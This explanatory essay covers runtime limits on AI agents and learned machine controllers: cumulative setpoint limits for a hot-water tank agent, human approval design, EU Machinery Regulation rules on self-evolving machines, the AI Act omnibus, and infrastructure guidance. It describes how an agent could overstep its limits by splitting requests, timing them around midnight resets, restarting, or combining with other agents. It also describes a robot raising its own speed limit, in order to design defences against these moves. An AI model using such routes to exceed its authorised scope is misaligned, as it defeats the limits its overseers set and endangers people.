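Now the agent makes ten requests of 1.9 °C each. Each is within the first row, but together they raise the setpoint by 19 °C, to 79 °C, without anyone's approval. The trip does not act because it is set to 95 °C. The agent can send all ten requests in a few seconds, although a 3 kW heater needs about an hour and a half to warm 200 litres by 19 °C. The 737 MAX had a similar flaw, because it limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total movement.

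Ordinary permission software has the same weakness. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that such software usually judges each request without any record of earlier ones. The paper covers business software, where an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but not to send an email after reading the file. A program that judges the tank's requests also needs a record of the earlier ones.

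The owner therefore adds a cumulative limit. The agent may raise the setpoint by a total of 4 °C without approval in any 24 hours:

| Request | New setpoint | Total unapproved rise | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 °C | 1.9 °C | The controller makes the change |
| 2 | 63.8 °C | 3.8 °C | The controller makes the change |
| 3 | 65.7 °C | 5.7 °C | The controller waits for approval |

If the total resets at midnight, the agent can raise the setpoint by 4 °C just before midnight and another 4 °C just after. A rolling window, which always covers the previous 24 hours, prevents this but still allows a drift of 4 °C a day, which would take the tank from 60 °C to 80 °C in five days. The owner can stop the drift with fixed bounds on the setpoint, such as 60 °C and 70 °C. The lower bound matters because three unapproved downward steps of 1.9 °C would take the water from 60 °C to 54.3 °C, where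 *Legionella* becomes a concern, and a trip at 95 °C does not protect against water that is too cool.

Counting every increase towards the agent's allowance, while letting the agent move back towards 60 °C freely, avoids two problems. If the controller counted only the net change, the agent could raise and lower the setpoint all day, switching the heater on and off, without using up its allowance. If the controller counted every movement, the agent might be unable to return to 60 °C after two increases.

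The total must be tracked per tank, not per agent. Otherwise, two agents with separate allowances could together raise the setpoint by 8 °C, and an agent that restarts could begin again from zero. An approval should also cover only the change that the person saw. If it reset the total, the agent could add another 4 °C without asking after each approved increase of 5 °C.

The owner cannot rely on reversing a mistake afterwards. Tallam lists rollback, or undoing an action, as a possible response to a problem, and it often works in software. But lowering the setpoint from 79 °C to 60 °C switches off the heater, and the water stays hot until it cools or somebody uses it. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded only 53% of the time, partly because some actions had nothing to reverse.

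AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, which is a good reason to keep the permission table, the running total and the trip value where the agent cannot write to them. For the tank, the agent's account should only be able to send requests.

### Approval by people

The second row of the permission table depends on the approver making a good decision. An approver who sees only the agent's explanation may accept the mistakes in it. "Raise the setpoint by 3 °C to meet morning demand" sounds equally reasonable whether the temperature sensor is working or has stuck at a low reading.

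The screen should therefore show information from the controller, not from the agent. For the tank, this would include the measured temperature and when it was taken, the total change over the past day, the distance to the nearest limit, and what will happen if nobody answers. A second sensor would help most, because it could reveal that the first has stuck. Qin and colleagues propose an interface that shows the action, the risk and the reason for referring the action to a person, and that records the decision.

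A request to heat the tank can wait hours for approval, but the warehouse robot has only 0.67 seconds, so a person can approve its movement only before it starts or after it has stopped. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot pauses when someone enters its workspace, refers the decision to a person and resumes once the area is clear.

An approval can also go out of date. If somebody approves a grasp 20 minutes after the robot requested it, a person may be standing beside the object by then. The system should repeat its state check when the approval arrives, and cancel requests that have been pending too long.

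Some designs let the model decide when to ask a person. This can catch unusual situations that no table covers, but a model that has misread the scene may still be confident. A fixed threshold sends the request to a person regardless of the model's confidence, so the model's questions should supplement the threshold, not replace it.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge which machine commands to approve. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, a random number generator supplied the approvals. The approval system blocked every medium- and high-risk request that lacked approval, and all of those requests went ahead when the researchers removed the system. This shows that the system enforced approvals, but the researchers leave how real people decide to a later study.

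Evidence from related work, such as HSE's one-in-ten failure rate for operators and the inattention of Uber's test operator, is discouraging. An approver's work can be just as uneventful. Suppose an agent sends 40 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, or about one every 50 days. A person who approves every request without reading it makes the right decision 1,999 times out of 2,000 and sees no sign of a problem for weeks.

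| Share of harmful requests that the approver misses | Average time between harmful changes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 500 days |
| 50% | 100 days |
| 100% | 50 days |

Spending five minutes to read each request properly would take more than three hours a day, and the workload limits for chemical plant alarms apply here too. The owner could reduce the number of requests by letting the agent make larger changes without approval, as long as the cumulative limit and the fixed bounds stay the same. An approver who sees two requests a day has time to compare each one with the tank's readings.

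Owners could also measure how well human approval works instead of assuming a figure. They could occasionally insert a request that the approver should refuse, much as technicians proof-test a trip, and set the controller to ignore that request even if the person approves it.

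## EU machinery law and government guidance: who may set and change a limit

The owner of the hot-water tank wrote the agent's permission table and could rewrite it at any time. For most industrial machines sold in the European Union, the law makes the manufacturer responsible for setting safety limits. The main text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

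The regulation covers robot arms, presses, forklift trucks and most other equipment with powered moving parts. Other laws cover most aircraft and road vehicles, so among the cases described so far the regulation matters most for robots. Several governments have also offered voluntary guidance on AI to owners of power plants, waterworks and other infrastructure since December 2025.

### The manufacturer sets the limits

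Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements, and its section 1.2.1 deals with control systems. The manufacturer must establish the limits of each safety function as part of the risk assessment. For a function that monitors a robot's speed, for example, the limit is the highest speed it permits. These figures come from the manufacturer's analysis or from standards such as ISO 10218, not from the regulation.

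The manufacturer must also design the control system so that neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. "Operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs the machine, so the requirement also covers changes by a technician who has the password. An instruction in the manual not to change the setting would not be enough.

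Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must also not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Like the other requirements in the annex, these apply only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard in the conditions the manufacturer foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations. They therefore cover an arm that could hit somebody outside its movement space.

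The risk assessment must also include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale from the way the machine is meant to evolve. If several machines work together as one, it must include the risks of their interaction too, which separate limits on each machine may not cover.

### A robot that learns a faster path

Suppose a robot arm carries parts from a conveyor to a bench. The manufacturer has limited its speed to 0.58 m/s, the figure calculated earlier for a 12 kg robot that could hit a person's chest, and has drawn a boundary around its working area. The arm moves at 0.5 m/s along a 1.2 m path, which takes 2.4 seconds. Its learning software then finds a 0.9 m path, which cuts the time by a quarter, to 1.8 seconds, without changing any limit.

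Other ways of saving time would break the rules:

| What the robot learns to do | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take a shorter path through open space | Yes | It keeps to its speed limit, task and space |
| Speed up from 0.5 to 0.55 m/s | Yes | The limit is 0.58 m/s |
| Raise its own speed limit to 0.8 m/s | No | A collision with a chest could exceed the force limit |
| Lower its own speed limit to 0.4 m/s | Yes, if moving slowly creates no hazard | The rule bars only hazardous changes to settings |
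| Cut across a corner outside the boundary, where it could hit somebody | No | It leaves its movement space |
| Stack the parts as well as carry them | No | Stacking is not part of its defined task, and a stack could fall on somebody |
| Pass close to a fixture at 0.5 m/s | No, if a hand could be trapped there | The limit for a trapped hand is 0.30 m/s |

The new path past the fixture is the hardest case, because the robot changes no setting and stays below its speed limit and inside its boundary. The path is arguably a rule the machine has generated, and it creates a hazard. The learning software may have no information about where people put their hands, so the manufacturer has to address the hazard in advance. The manufacturer could draw the boundary farther from the fixture or set a speed limit of 0.30 m/s near it.

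For the same reason, the learning software is poorly suited to assessing whether a change to its own limits would be hazardous. The simplest design lets it read the limits but not write them.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own products before they attach the CE mark. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories that require third-party assessment, two of which concern machine learning. The first is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. The second is machines with such systems built in, though the requirement covers only the built-in system. The assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state.

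The path-learning software would not need this assessment if a separate, conventional safety function enforced the speed limit and the boundary. A neural network that detects people and decides how much the robot must slow down does ensure a safety function, so if it also counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer must go to a notified body. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep learned software out of their safety functions. Engineers recommend the same for trips in chemical plants.

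Another list, in Part B of Annex I, includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which discusses the regulation with the European Commission, manufacturers of these products may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need a notified body.

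### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation's lists of definitions do not include "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the vast majority of AI systems in use keep the same parameters after training rather than continuing to learn. Most learned safety systems therefore fall within the two machine-learning categories if the term covers systems with fixed parameters, and almost none do if it covers only systems that continue to learn.

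Intertek favours a broad reading based on what a system can do. In a shorter post, it argues that a model with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. It lists anomaly detection and predictive maintenance among the uses affected. However, such software would need third-party assessment under these categories only if it also ensured a safety function.

The narrow reading is that a system evolves only if its behaviour changes after the sale. The regulation's wording gives this some support, because it refers to a learning phase and to hazards from a machine's "intended evolution". A frozen network would not count as evolving under this reading, because its response to a given camera image stays the same.

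The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the reasons for requiring outside assessment support the broad one. One of the grounds on which the Commission can put a product in the compulsory group is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. It is difficult to show how rarely a network will miss a person, whether or not the network is frozen. Both sides can have money at stake, since Intertek sells assessments and manufacturers would save by avoiding them.

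The choice between the two readings may make little difference at first for a people-detecting camera sold as a separate device, because the camera is in Part B under both. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that harmonised standards on AI were not yet available under the regulation. Without standards that cover all the requirements, the camera's manufacturer would need a notified body. But if a robot manufacturer builds its own camera system into an arm, Part B may not apply, and the narrow reading could remove the need for outside assessment.

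Official guidance may narrow the disagreement. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a sheet on the two machine-learning categories. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission plans to publish its guide to the regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the draft chapters may still change.

### Changing a limit after the sale

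If a factory changes a limit after buying a machine, the European Parliament and Council may treat the change as a "substantial modification". A physical or digital change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either additional measures for stability or strength, or a new guard or protective device that means modifying the existing safety controls.

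Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer for the affected machine, including the conformity assessment. Private individuals who alter a machine for their own use are exempt.

Suppose the factory raises the robot's limit from 0.58 to 0.8 m/s, and this requires a laser scanner that stops the arm when somebody approaches. Connecting the scanner means modifying the safety controls, so the factory becomes the manufacturer. If a plain fence were enough and the safety controls could stay unchanged, the same increase in speed might not make the factory the manufacturer. The definition depends on what the change requires, so the factory would still become the manufacturer if it raised the speed and left out the scanner.

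Under EU machinery law, the factory takes over responsibility for the limit, and a third party reviews the change beforehand only if the product is in a listed category. The American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, instead requires the regulator's advance approval for some changes.

The definition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. A manufacturer could therefore sell a robot that it plans to retrain every month, but its original risk assessment would have to cover the foreseeable results of the retraining. This assessment is much easier if the speed limit and the boundary stay fixed while the network changes.

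### Records for five years and for one year

The control system must log interventions and every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale. This log must remain available for five years after the upload. In self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety-related decisions, such as whether to slow down for a person. The machine or its owner must keep these data for one year.

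Suppose somebody uploads new safety software to the robot on 1 March 2027, and the robot injures a worker on 10 June 2028. Investigators can identify the software version, because that record lasts until March 2032, but they can count on decision data only from 10 June 2027 onwards. If the software had gradually worsened since the upload, they might have no data from its first three months to compare with the day of the accident. A cautious owner would keep a sample of the early data for longer.

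The only purpose of both sets of records is to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies. This section does not give an injured worker or a safety representative a right to see them.

Another section, 1.1.9, requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not. If someone raised a speed limit for one night shift and lowered it before morning, the evidence should show both changes.

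### What a remote supervisor may do

The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck in a warehouse. A supervisor may oversee it remotely and need not watch constantly, because the machine must send an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires somebody to intervene.

Section 3.2.4 allows a supervisor to use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may not use it to raise a speed limit or approve a trip outside the permitted area. The machine must carry out its own safety functions even while it follows the supervisor's orders, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

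The supervisor can use these powers only with a direct or indirect view of the machine and its working area, and only while the protective devices are working. If dirt blocks the laser scanner, the supervisor cannot drive the truck back to its base remotely, so somebody has to go and clean the scanner. Read literally, the same condition would also prevent a remote stop when the scanner fails. The machine therefore has to stop by itself, as the regulation requires when protective devices are no longer fully effective.

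Uber's test car depended on its operator to brake hard in an emergency. Under the machinery rules, a remote supervisor can add to the machine's own protection but not replace it.

### Machinery and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B laws, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the product law has to contain the technical requirements.

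The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

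The additions must reflect the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, products that comply with the relevant AI Act standards are presumed to meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI.

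The lawmakers' stated reason was that the two laws might overlap. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine. An article in Social Europe by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says that parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance to make European companies more competitive.

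The ETUC opposes the move. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and the Omnibus confirms that manufacturers under Section A can build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. The ETUC also fears that the Commission will weaken the requirements when it transfers them, and calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo".

The complaint that the move causes delay is only partly fair. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products under Section A to 2 August 2028, so manufacturers would have had to wait until then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move does change what happens if the Commission is late, because the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply to machinery automatically.

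From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will restrict what self-evolving machines may do and require outside assessment of some learned safety systems, so the ETUC also overstates the gap when it writes that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But the regulation does not yet have detailed rules on training data or quality management for AI. In March 2027, a manufacturer could sell a people-detecting network with no specific legal requirement that its training images include people crouching or carrying boxes, though the general duty to make the machine safe would still apply.

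The ETUC is also concerned about the definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus changed. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance do not perform a safety function. The ETUC gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague. Automatic emergency braking seems to fit the new definition well, but the provider determines the intended purpose and might describe the same system as driver assistance. The system should still count because its failure would endanger people, if regulators apply that part of the definition firmly.

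The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that a safety component is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product also requires third-party assessment. If a frozen network does not count as "self-evolving", the manufacturer of a robot with one built in might therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the requirements that the Commission has to add by 2028.

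### Voluntary guidance for infrastructure operators

In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners from five other countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and imposes no requirements.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI system actively updates the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that bring a person into the decision. They also recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output quality falls too low.

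Their advice on language models is stronger. They "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can be unreliable and produce plausible but false information. The agencies expect language models to work mainly in business systems, using data exported from the plant, and predictive models to run closer to the equipment. Under this advice, a language model could still request a new setpoint, provided that something else decides whether the request is safe.

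The guidance leaves the operator to set every safety value. Its only performance figures, such as a target of 25% less downtime, come from a fictional plan for generator maintenance. A plant can calculate its own thresholds the way operators calculate the gaps between the alarm and the trip on a fuel tank.

Suppose a learned controller heats a process that has a separate trip at 90 °C. An operator needs ten minutes to respond to an alarm, and the old automatic controller needs four minutes to stop a rise in temperature. Ignoring sensor error, the highest usable thresholds are:

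| | Fastest rise of 1 °C a minute | Fastest rise of 2 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| A person must intervene | 80 °C | 70 °C |
| The old controller takes over | 86 °C | 82 °C |
| The trip acts | 90 °C | 90 °C |

A threshold for the quality of the AI's output involves a different compromise, between false alarms and delay. Suppose the controller predicts the temperature every five minutes, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the plant returns to the old controller whenever one prediction is off by more than 2 °C, it will switch about 13 times a day even when nothing is wrong. If it waits for three such errors in a row, and the errors are independent, it will switch needlessly only about once in five weeks. But ten minutes pass between the first error and the third, and in that time the process could warm from 80 °C to the trip at 90 °C. The plant therefore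 needs the temperature thresholds as well.

The operator must also decide who may restore AI control afterwards and on what evidence. The agencies suggest that supplier contracts specify when AI features can be switched off, and that the operator control the switch. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it, a risk that already exists at the distillation column in Yokkaichi.

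The agencies write that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators' processes mature, but anomaly detection is better used alongside a fixed trip than in place of one. It can reveal a faulty pump long before the temperature reaches any fixed limit. But if engineers regularly retrain the detector on recent data, it may learn to treat a slow drift as normal, whereas a trip set at 90 °C acts at that temperature regardless of earlier readings.

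### Standards for AI in safety functions

The agencies also note that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. ISO and IEC have begun to address this with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI systems, which IBF Solutions describes as the first basis of its kind. A technical report provides information but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot prove that a product is safe by claiming to comply with it.

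ISO and IEC have been developing a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. A 2021 report, ISO/TR 22100-5, relates machine learning to ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks. IBF Solutions reports that the draft of the new ISO 12100 includes the report's material and covers unintended self-developing behaviour.

A finished standard brings legal benefits under the Machinery Regulation only after the Commission lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first list under the new regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group. Until a listed standard covers learned safety functions, a manufacturer who wants to use a neural network to stop a robot will have to persuade a notified body, case by case, that the network misses people rarely enough.
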